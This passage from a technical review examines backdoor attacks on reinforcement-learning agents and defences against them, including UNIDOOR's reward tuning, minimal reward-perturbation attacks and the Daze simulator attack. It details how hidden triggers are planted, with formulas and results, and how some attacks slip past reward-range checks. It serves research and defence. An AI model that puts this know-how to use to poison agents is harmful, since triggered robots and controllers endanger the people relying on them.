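$$\text{drift}_t=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a clean car turns right with an average probability of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent that turns right with probability 0.9 adds 128 to the score from that action alone. The program flags a run when a score combining the average drift and the share of very unusual steps passes the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty raises a false alarm.

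A second part of the program tries to repair the behaviour while the agent runs. After five unusual steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that point in clean runs. It does not require retraining the agent or knowing what the trigger looks like.

The tests covered TrojDRL's three attacks on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, as well as trojans in agents that compete or cooperate with others. In the Atari games, the area under the detection curve was above 0.90, so a randomly chosen poisoned run got a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. With the repair switched on, a triggered Seaquest agent scored 1,656 points instead of 141, close to its normal 1,663.

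*BehaviorGuard* also includes a test against a bounded-reward attack modelled on the one Rathbun and colleagues published in 2025. Its recovery rate, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a full return to clean performance, was 1.09. The rates for SHINE and BIRD, two earlier defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent, were 0.72 and 0.64. Rathbun and colleagues had written that no existing defence was immediately applicable to attacks like theirs, and this result is some evidence that one now is. But the description of the test mentions only bounded changes to rewards, so it isn't clear whether the attack also rewrote actions. *BehaviorGuard* attributes the weaker results of SHINE and BIRD to attacks that hide unusual rewards, but bounding rewards during training doesn't stop an agent's score from collapsing when the trigger appears later.

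The method's scores depend on comparing the suspect policy with clean runs, but the defender in this scenario can only download a finished policy. A defender who already has a trustworthy agent for the same task has less need of a suspect one. The comparison also needs recalibrating whenever conditions change.

The repair also works surprisingly well. In Breakout the defended agent averaged 518 points under the trigger, more than the 445 it scored normally, even though the replacement actions follow a schedule and ignore the ball's position. The proposed explanation is a "regularization" effect, which the experiments do not test. Testing the defence against attackers who know about it is left to future work.

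### Plan2Cleanse searches for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats a defender's search for triggers as a planning problem. The method needs a simulator but no access to the agent's network or training data. A tree search tries sequences of inputs, follows up those that lower the agent's reward, and keeps those that reliably cause a failure. If one of these sequences appears when the agent is in use, the method simulates several responses over a short period and picks the one with the best result.

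For image triggers the search is simpler. The program divides an Atari screen into a grid of 49 cells, hides one cell at a time and checks which action the agent would take. If only one of the cells changes the action when hidden, that cell gets a vote. Over many frames, the votes concentrate on the trigger's location. In a test with four trigger patterns, between 70 and 94 per cent of the votes went to the correct region. When a clean agent was shown the same kind of patch, only 18 frames in 1,000 produced a vote.

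Chen and colleagues planted their Atari trojans with the SleeperNets method, so their results are relevant to adaptive poisoning, which *BehaviorGuard* did not cover. In Pong, where they scored each episode on a single point, the trigger lowered the agent's average from 1.00 to 0.03 and the defence raised it to 0.95. In Breakout, with shortened games, the trigger cut the score from 22.9 to 16.3 and the defence raised it to 20.5. BIRD and another earlier method did about as well, but both need clean data.

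They did not test the search on an agent poisoned under reward bounds. Since the search ignores training rewards, and the Q-Incept experiments used the same sort of visible patch on Atari, there is no obvious reason for it to do worse on such an agent.

The larger limitation is that the grid search finds a patch only in frames that contain it. In the experiment on trigger patterns, the patch was present in a tenth of the frames, but a buyer who tests an agent before anyone has shown it the trigger has no such frames. The tree search for longer triggers generates its own inputs. It found working triggers in 99.7 per cent of trials on a simulated humanoid runner, against 60.9 per cent for PolicyCleanse, an earlier method. On a wireless-network task whose trojans rarely responded to their trigger, the rate fell to 73.5 per cent, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a search can miss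 rare triggers.

Protection also takes computing time. Each corrected action in Pong requires about 1,000 simulated steps. *PolicyGuard* (2026) avoids simulation by flagging suspicious steps from the agent's behaviour alone, but the defender must still decide what the agent should do after a warning.

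## Smaller reward changes and attacks that leave rewards alone, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 adaptive rule needed very large false rewards, which Q-Incept avoided in 2025 by rewriting recorded actions. Other researchers tried to make the reward changes smaller, and some left rewards unchanged. Their methods are hard to classify as "static" or "adaptive" because a false reward can vary with the state, the stage of training or both, and the attacker may compute it without estimating the victim's current values.

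### UNIDOOR tunes one number during training

The right size for a fixed bonus differs from task to task, a problem that also affected the 2024 experiments. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran TrojDRL's fixed reward on six control tasks with 38 planted behaviours and found no single value that worked for all of them. They instead search for the value while the victim trains.

On a poisoned step, the attacker adds the trigger and sets the reward to $+r^\dagger$ for the target action and $-r^\dagger$ for any other. The scheme adapts $r^\dagger$ over training, but at any moment the value is the same in every triggered state. For example, the car would get the same bonus for turning right on a dangerous bend as on a wide, straight road.

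The attacker sets $r^\dagger$ from two running scores. One is the victim's ordinary return, smoothed over many episodes and rescaled so that 0 is the worst expected result and 1 the best. The other is the share of triggered observations on which the agent takes the target action. The attacker compares each score with a schedule that rises steadily to 0.97, reaching it halfway through training for the planted behaviour and three-quarters of the way through for the ordinary task. Poisoning starts only after the first ten episodes, or once the ordinary score reaches 0.05, because the planted task is easier and the agent could learn it instead of the ordinary one.

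Suppose the search has a lower limit of 1 and $r^\dagger$ is 3. If the ordinary task is on schedule but the planted behaviour lags, the attacker adds a fixed step, say 1, making $r^\dagger$ 4 and the upper limit $2\times4-1=7$. Once the planted behaviour has settled, the attacker narrows the range. If performance on the ordinary task then falls behind and keeps falling, 4 becomes the upper limit and $r^\dagger$ drops to 3, the midpoint of 1 and 4 rounded up because the limits are whole numbers. If the planted behaviour slips after that, 3 becomes the lower limit and $r^\dagger$ goes back up to 4, the rounded midpoint of 3 and 4.

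This automates the search for a workable $c$ that Rathbun and colleagues did by hand in 2024. It relies on the observation that a larger bonus helps the planted behaviour and hurts ordinary play, which Ma and colleagues do not prove. No search can succeed where no value of $c$ works, as is the case for a plain $\pm c$ in the combined survival-and-race environment. On a fixed share of poisoned steps, Ma and colleagues' attacker also replaces the recorded action with the target action, much as in Q-Incept, so the bonus has less to outweigh.

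### What the tuning adds

The experiments covered 11 tasks and three training algorithms, with three seeds per setting. Ma and colleagues took only the reward rule from each rival attack. The table covers agents with a single planted behaviour, and each cell gives the ordinary score as a share of the best expected result, then the attack success rate. The column for predator-prey, a game with several agents, shows the runs with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions.

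| Reward rule | Average of all tasks | Hopper | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 (TrojDRL) | 90.8% / 57.6% | 44.2% / 99.5% | 100% / 2.8% |
| Add 10 for the target action | 75.4% / 73.6% | 21.8% / 99.4% | 100% / 20.5% |
| Smallest positive reward (BadRL) | 98.4% / 29.8% | 98.0% / 11.0% | 100% / 1.5% |
| Tuned $r^\dagger$ | 93.9% / 85.0% | 81.9% / 84.6% | 93.9% / 78.2% |

A bonus of 1 was too large for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and a bonus of 10 was too small for Predator-prey. This is good evidence that no constant bonus suits every task. It is weaker evidence against BadRL, because the comparison left out BadRL's choice of states and its tuned trigger. Going by Ma and colleagues' description of the rule, the comparison also left out the penalty for other actions, and TrojDRL had failed on Breakout without that penalty.

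Without the tuning, attack success on three robot tasks in the PyBullet simulator fell from 88.8 to 1.1 per cent. This doesn't show that tuning is necessary, because TrojDRL's plain ±1 averaged about 97 per cent success on the same tasks. The untuned reward must have been far too small, and may have been the value from which the search begins. It is fairer to compare the tuned version with ±1. The tuned version had lower success, at 89 per cent, but its agents kept 90 per cent of the ordinary score instead of 72.

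The attack poisoned a larger share of the data than the 2024 experiments, which had capped the rate at 0.5 per cent or less. Ma and colleagues tried rates from one step in 64 to one in 16, or 1.6 to 6.3 per cent, and saw little difference. To check for stealth, they compared the finished agent's states, network activity and visible behaviour with a clean agent's, but they did not check the rewards.

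Ma and colleagues left SleeperNets out of their comparison because they considered it task-specific and dependent on expert knowledge. That seems harsh, since SleeperNets applies the same rule in every state, although its constants do need choosing. Without the comparison, we can't tell from these results whether tuning one number works as well as cancelling the value of the next state.

### The smallest change that makes a policy optimal

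Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues of 2020, treated the size of the reward change as the thing to minimise. Their attacker first writes down a complete target policy $\pi^\dagger$. In ordinary states it copies a normally trained agent, and in triggered states it takes a bad action. The attacker then looks for changes $\Delta(s,a)$ to the rewards that solve

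$$\min_\Delta\ \tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\Delta(s,a)^2$$

subject to two conditions for every state and action:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Delta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+\epsilon\quad\text{for every }a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)$$

The first condition is the Bellman equation with the altered rewards, where $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The second makes the target policy's action better than every alternative by a margin of at least $\epsilon$. Rakhsha and colleagues solved a problem of the same form in 2020 for an attacker who knew the environment. Here the attacker doesn't know $P$ and has to learn from the victim's training data.

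Squaring the changes favours many small ones over a few large ones. If the attacker makes up a difference of 4.5 with one reward, the sum of squares is 20.25. Ten changes of 0.45 make up the same difference, ignoring discounting, and the sum of squares is about 2. The attacker therefore spreads the poison over the ordinary steps that follow a triggered state. Spreading the changes is also how the car on the bend could be turned with changes of less than 1 in the setting without a trigger.

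To find the changes, the attacker trains two neural networks alongside the victim. One estimates $\Delta$. The other, $\bar Q$, estimates the action values that the poisoned rewards ought to produce. After each round of play, the attacker moves $\Delta(s,a)$ towards

$$\bar Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,\bar Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$$

which is the reward change needed to make $\bar Q$ consistent. The attacker then adjusts $\bar Q$ in the direction that shrinks $\Delta$ and restores the margin. Writing $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise, the new target for an action outside the target policy is

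$$\bar Q(s,a)-\Delta(s,a)-\rho\,\big[\bar Q(s,a)+\epsilon-\bar Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big]_+$$

For the target policy's action, the last term has the opposite sign and sums the shortfalls against all the other actions. The constant $\rho$ weights the shortfalls. If the target action has a value of 3, another action has 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the shortfall is 2.5, and the updates raise the 3 and lower the 5. A third update raises the value of the next state by $\gamma\Delta(s,a)$, which shifts part of the required change to later steps.

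Zhang, Lu and colleagues say the first update raises the false reward whenever the target action's $\bar Q$ is low. Taken alone, their formula does the opposite, because a lower $\bar Q(s,a)$ gives a lower $\Delta(s,a)$. The reward rises only after the margin term has raised $\bar Q$.

### Adaptive to what?

None of these formulas contains the victim's current values. The false reward varies by state and changes while the attacker's networks learn, but once they converge, it is a fixed function of the state and action, so the attack becomes non-adaptive by the 2020 definition. Under SleeperNets, by contrast, the false reward for a given state and action keeps changing as long as the victim keeps improving.

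The attacker needs to know what normal behaviour looks like. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say their attacker has no prior knowledge of the environment's rewards or transitions, but the attacker begins by training a normal policy in the standard way, which requires access to the victim's task or something close to it. Rathbun and colleagues had criticised BadRL for the same requirement.

The trigger is also different, because it is a state that occurs naturally, though rarely, under a normal policy. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the trigger is a cart position more than 0.5 to the right of the centre. In Hopper, it is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. The attacker therefore never edits an observation during training and only has to fake the position or angle later, when the agent is in use. This abandons the assumption that triggered states never arise naturally,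 so a cart that drifts too far to the right by itself will set off the planted behaviour.

The poisoning rate $\beta$ therefore does not reflect how much this attack interferes with training. The attacker inserts no triggers during training, so $\beta$ is zero, but the rewards on all ordinary steps can change. Rathbun and colleagues required in 2025 that rewards between benign states keep their true values, and this attack breaks that rule everywhere. The margin condition adds to the interference because it also applies in benign states. On a wide, straight road where several steering angles are equally good, the attacker must alter rewards just to put the normal agent's choice ahead by $\epsilon$.

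### How small the changes were

Zhang, Lu and colleagues report the size of the reward changes for CartPole only. They summed the squared differences from the true reward, once over triggered states and once over states sampled from the whole space. Over triggered states, the sum was 1.64 for their method, 4.00 for a fixed penalty on non-target actions, and 5.00 for an attacker who always gives the largest or smallest reward. Over the sampled states, the sums were much closer, at 1.58, 1.75 and 1.99. All the attacks worked, making the pole fall after fewer than 20 steps instead of nearly 500.

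The similar scores of 1.64 and 1.58 mean that the attack altered ordinary steps about as much as triggered ones. A search for unusual rewards only near the trigger would find less than under the other attacks, but a sample of ordinary steps would reveal more. Both kinds of change are easy to detect in CartPole because it gives a reward of exactly 1 on every step. Its $L$ and $U$ are therefore equal, and any change fails a range check.

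For the two harder robots, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, Zhang, Lu and colleagues report only returns. Each cell shows the loss in return relative to a normal agent, first without the trigger and then with it, averaged over five runs.

| Margin $\epsilon$ | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.6% / 72.1% | 9.0% / 63.8% |
| 0.1 | 23.4% / 68.4% | 3.8% / 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 6.7% / 85.0% | 4.6% / 71.3% |
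| 0.5 | 2.2% / 82.3% | 25.6% / 84.9% |
| 2 | 6.1% / 85.6% | 20.6% / 83.8% |
| 4 | 19.4% / 78.5% | 23.9% / 89.2% |

The abstract's figures for Hopper, a benign loss of 2.18 per cent and a triggered loss of 82.31 per cent, come from $\epsilon=0.5$, while those for Walker2D, 4.59 and 71.27 per cent, come from $\epsilon=0.25$. At 0.5, the Walker2D agent lost a quarter of its ordinary return. The benign losses follow no clear pattern, and for Hopper the smallest margins did more harm than the middle ones. Without standard deviations, much of that could be ordinary variation between training runs, and Hopper's 2.18 per cent could be partly luck.

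The losses with the trigger are large at every setting, but a normal agent barely reacted to the same trigger, scoring 3,449 on Hopper with it and 3,486 without it. This control, which the 2024 experiments lacked, shows that the poisoning caused the collapse. The lost return doesn't measure how often the attack succeeded, though, because the target was one particular set of joint movements that make the robot fall, and a robot can fall in many other ways.

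The paper has no theorem to show that the victim will learn $\pi^\dagger$. The penalty method enforces the margin only approximately, and the experiments kept $\rho$ at 20, although the method calls for raising it during training. A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose the attacker must overturn a lead of $g$ by changing one reward by $x$. The $x$ that minimises $\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac{\rho}{2}(g+\epsilon-x)^2$ is

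$$x=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,(g+\epsilon)$$

With $\rho=20$, the target action ends up ahead only if $g<20\epsilon$, so a margin of 0.01 could overturn leads below 0.2, and a margin of 4 could overturn leads below 80. Spreading the change over several rewards raises these limits. The CartPole results fit this account, since the loss under the trigger grew steadily from 4.7 per cent at a margin of 0.01 to 70.7 per cent at a margin of 4.

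### Rewards that keep to the Bellman equation

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces SpecDRL, which reads finished episodes as SleeperNets does. The attacker hides the trigger in the parts of the observation that matter least and chooses which steps to poison based on the return still to come and the error in the predicted value. The attacker then sets rewards with a rule that the paper calls Bellman-consistent. The paper claims that this rule keeps value functions consistent to within $\epsilon$ and limits how far the overall return can move. Across 12 Atari games, the paper reports near-perfect attack success and normal play when the trigger is absent.

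How much such a limit is worth depends on $\epsilon$ and on which states it covers. If the poisoned values break the true Bellman equation by at most $\epsilon$ at each step, they can differ from the true values by at most

$$\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon+\gamma^2\epsilon+\dots=\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

which is $100\,\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$. If the limit also applied in triggered states, the attacker could never overturn a lead of more than twice that amount. A tight limit would then rule out success wherever the target action is costly. If it applied only in benign states, it would resemble the second lemma of SleeperNets with some tolerance added.

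A limit on the return also does little to restrict individual rewards, since SleeperNets' huge false rewards on the straight road left the discounted return unchanged. The success rate on Atari games is also hard to interpret, because agents trained on them are easy to poison with much cruder rewards.

An attack can also adapt its choice of steps. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker uses each action's advantage, a measure closely related to BadRL's attack value, to place a limited number of triggers at steps that decide the outcome. The triggers are printable patterns from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and the tests included a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

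### Punishing the agent through the simulator

Rathbun and colleagues stopped using rewards entirely in their 2026 attack, Daze. The attacker develops a simulator that the victim downloads. The victim's own code computes the rewards, so the attacker can neither read nor change them, but can still choose what the agent sees and which action the simulator carries out.

The simulator behaves normally until, with probability $\beta$, it adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and resumes normal behavior. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random actions instead. During that time, the simulator marks each observation, for instance with added noise, so that the agent can tell it is "dazed".

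Suppose the car can steer left, straight or right on the left-hand bend, and only steering left keeps it on the road. At $\gamma=0.99$, a car that obeys the trigger keeps driving and has a discounted return of 100. A car that refuses gets a random steering action and stays on the road one time in three, so its expected return is at most about 33. Every reward the agent receives is the true reward for what happened.

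The bounded-reward condition, $U-L>\gamma\Delta V$, was hard for the attacker to meet because the target action led to a worse state. Daze makes $\Delta V$ negative, so the attacker no longer has to outweigh it. A longer horizon now helps the attacker, since a random action puts more future reward at risk.

The theory depends on random behaviour performing poorly. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if its choices do better than picking actions uniformly at random, and they assume that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one that does better in every state. Under that assumption, they state two theorems: a policy that is optimal in the poisoned process always takes the target action in triggered states, and it is also optimal in the true environment. The second holds because an optimal agent always takes the target action, so it never enters a dazed state and experiences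 the true environment.

The assumption fails in some ordinary tasks, for example when two routes are equally good. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the result should still hold if the agent can later reach a state where random actions lower its return. This is plausible, since a dazed car on a straight road will eventually come to a bend, but they don't prove it.

With continuous actions, the first theorem as printed is slightly too strong. The poisoned process accepts any action within a distance $\tau$ of the target, so the agent has no reason to come closer. The theorem can therefore guarantee only an error of at most $\tau$, which means an exact match only when $\tau$ is zero.

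The working version also differs from the process in the theorems, where an obedient agent moves on at once. A simulator cannot query the policy for the action it would have taken without the trigger, so it shows the clean state and waits for another action. The victim's code still computes a reward for that pause, and everything after it arrives one step later. For the car this makes no difference, because $1+0.99\times100=100$. In a task with a single reward at the end, obeying would be worth only $0.99$ of the normal value, and being dazed would have to lower that value by more than 1 per cent for the agent to learn to obey.

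### Daze against attacks that change rewards

Rathbun and colleagues first tested Daze on tasks with continuous actions, where the 2024 theory stopped working. Three of the tasks use standard simulated robots. In "Intersection", a wheeled robot must cross without hitting another, and in "Waiter", a robot carries a ball to a table. The rival attacks were TrojDRL and SleeperNets, using rewards that depend on the distance from the target action. All the agents trained with PPO at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, and an attack succeeded if the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target.

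| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Benign return, Daze / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 / 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 / 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0% | −5.1 / −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 / 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 / 441 |

Daze had a success rate above 92 per cent in every task. SleeperNets had a higher success rate on Intersection, but its agents there averaged only 159 in ordinary play. The standard deviation was 138, so some runs must have gone badly.

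Reward poisoning can work with continuous actions, despite the older attacks' poor scores. Ma and colleagues reported 95 to 99.5 per cent success with a static ±1 on PyBullet versions of the same three robots, though the attack badly hurt ordinary play in Hopper and Half Cheetah. Their tests used another simulator, other target actions and probably more poisoned data. They also gave a flat bonus for any action close enough to the target, and the choice between a flat bonus and one that depends on distance may matter a good deal. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the older attacks may need better extensions to continuous actions. They left out Q-Incept because its method of picking the best action doesn't carry over to continuous actions.

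On four Atari games, at a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, Daze succeeded 97.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time. SleeperNets reached 100 per cent on all four, apparently with no limits on its rewards. In the 2025 tests, which used the same games and rate but bounded rewards, SleeperNets reached only 0 per cent on Frogger and 11.3 per cent on Pacman. The difference shows how much SleeperNets relied on rewards outside those bounds, which Daze does not need. This comparison is more useful than the one between benign returns. Rathbun and colleagues say that Daze's benign returns were much better than its rivals', but SleeperNets and TrojDRL both scored higher on Breakout, and the standard deviations are mostly larger than the differences between methods.

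The poisoning rate understates the interference here too, because the simulator also takes control during dazed steps. These added 0.12 to 0.23 per cent of training on the Atari games and 2 per cent on Half Cheetah, bringing the Half Cheetah total to 3 per cent. Rathbun and colleagues report that higher poisoning rates didn't help the rival attacks.

The length of the punishment mattered more than the number of triggers. The number of steps the agent spends dazed is proportional to the distance between its action and the target action, and a factor $k$ scales that number. This table gives the success rate on Hopper.

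| $k$ | $\beta=0.25\%$ | $\beta=0.5\%$ | $\beta=1\%$ | $\beta=2\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

According to the theorems, a single random step is enough punishment to make refusing worse. But at $k=1$, when the agent lost control for only a step or two, PPO mostly failed to learn the planted behaviour, and showing the trigger more often didn't make up for this. At $k=16$ and a rate of 2 per cent, the benign return also fell to 1,408, about two-thirds of a clean agent's.

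Daze has an advantage with algorithms that reuse old data, because the rewards it leaves in the replay buffer are true, while an adaptive false reward becomes outdated as the agent improves. In tests with TD3, the success rate was at least 99.5 per cent on all three standard robots. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to TD3's use of the next state's estimated value, which lets it learn directly that dazed states are bad. With DQN, success on Q\*bert was 96.5 per cent at a rate of 0.3 per cent. On Breakout it was 74.1 per cent, rising to 90.1 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Returns were close to normal, but the TD3 comparison for Hopper can't be judged because the clean agent's score and standard deviation are identical to those in the PPO table, which looks like a copying error.

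In the robot demonstrations, agents trained in simulation controlled physical robots with depth cameras. When the trigger was in view, the Intersection robot accelerated into the other robot, and the Waiter robot turned sharply left and dropped its ball. The published speed measurements come from two runs of a policy on each task, so they show that the behaviour can transfer to hardware but not how often it does.

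### What a trainer could check, and other ways in

Checking the range of rewards in a Daze training record, or recomputing them with a trusted reward function, reveals nothing because every reward is correct for the state that the simulator reached. As with Q-Incept, the evidence is in the transitions, and replaying the recorded actions in a trusted simulator could reveal it. Rathbun and colleagues advise using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code people can inspect. They warn that Daze's random actions and altered images may look like domain randomisation, the common practice of varying a simulator so that agents cope better with the real world. Defences that compare an agent with clean runs are also hard to use if the only available environment is the poisoned one.

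*Fox in the Henhouse* (2026) presents an attack that works through a policy the victim obtains from a third party and trains alongside, rather than through the simulator. The supplied policy takes only legal actions in the shared environment and has no access to the victim's rewards, observations or parameters. With 3 per cent of the data corrupted, the attack had a peak success rate above 90 per cent and cut the victim's return by 80 per cent.

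An attacker can also plant a backdoor after training. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2026), Vyas, Caron and colleagues object that research on these attacks has concentrated on the training stage, and describe a way to add a backdoor to a finished agent without its training data. *TrojanTO* (2026) does the same for trajectory-optimisation models, which learn to continue sequences of recorded behaviour much as a language model continues text. Existing attacks that falsify rewards throughout training were largely ineffective against these models, which the paper attributes to the models' size and the way they model sequences.
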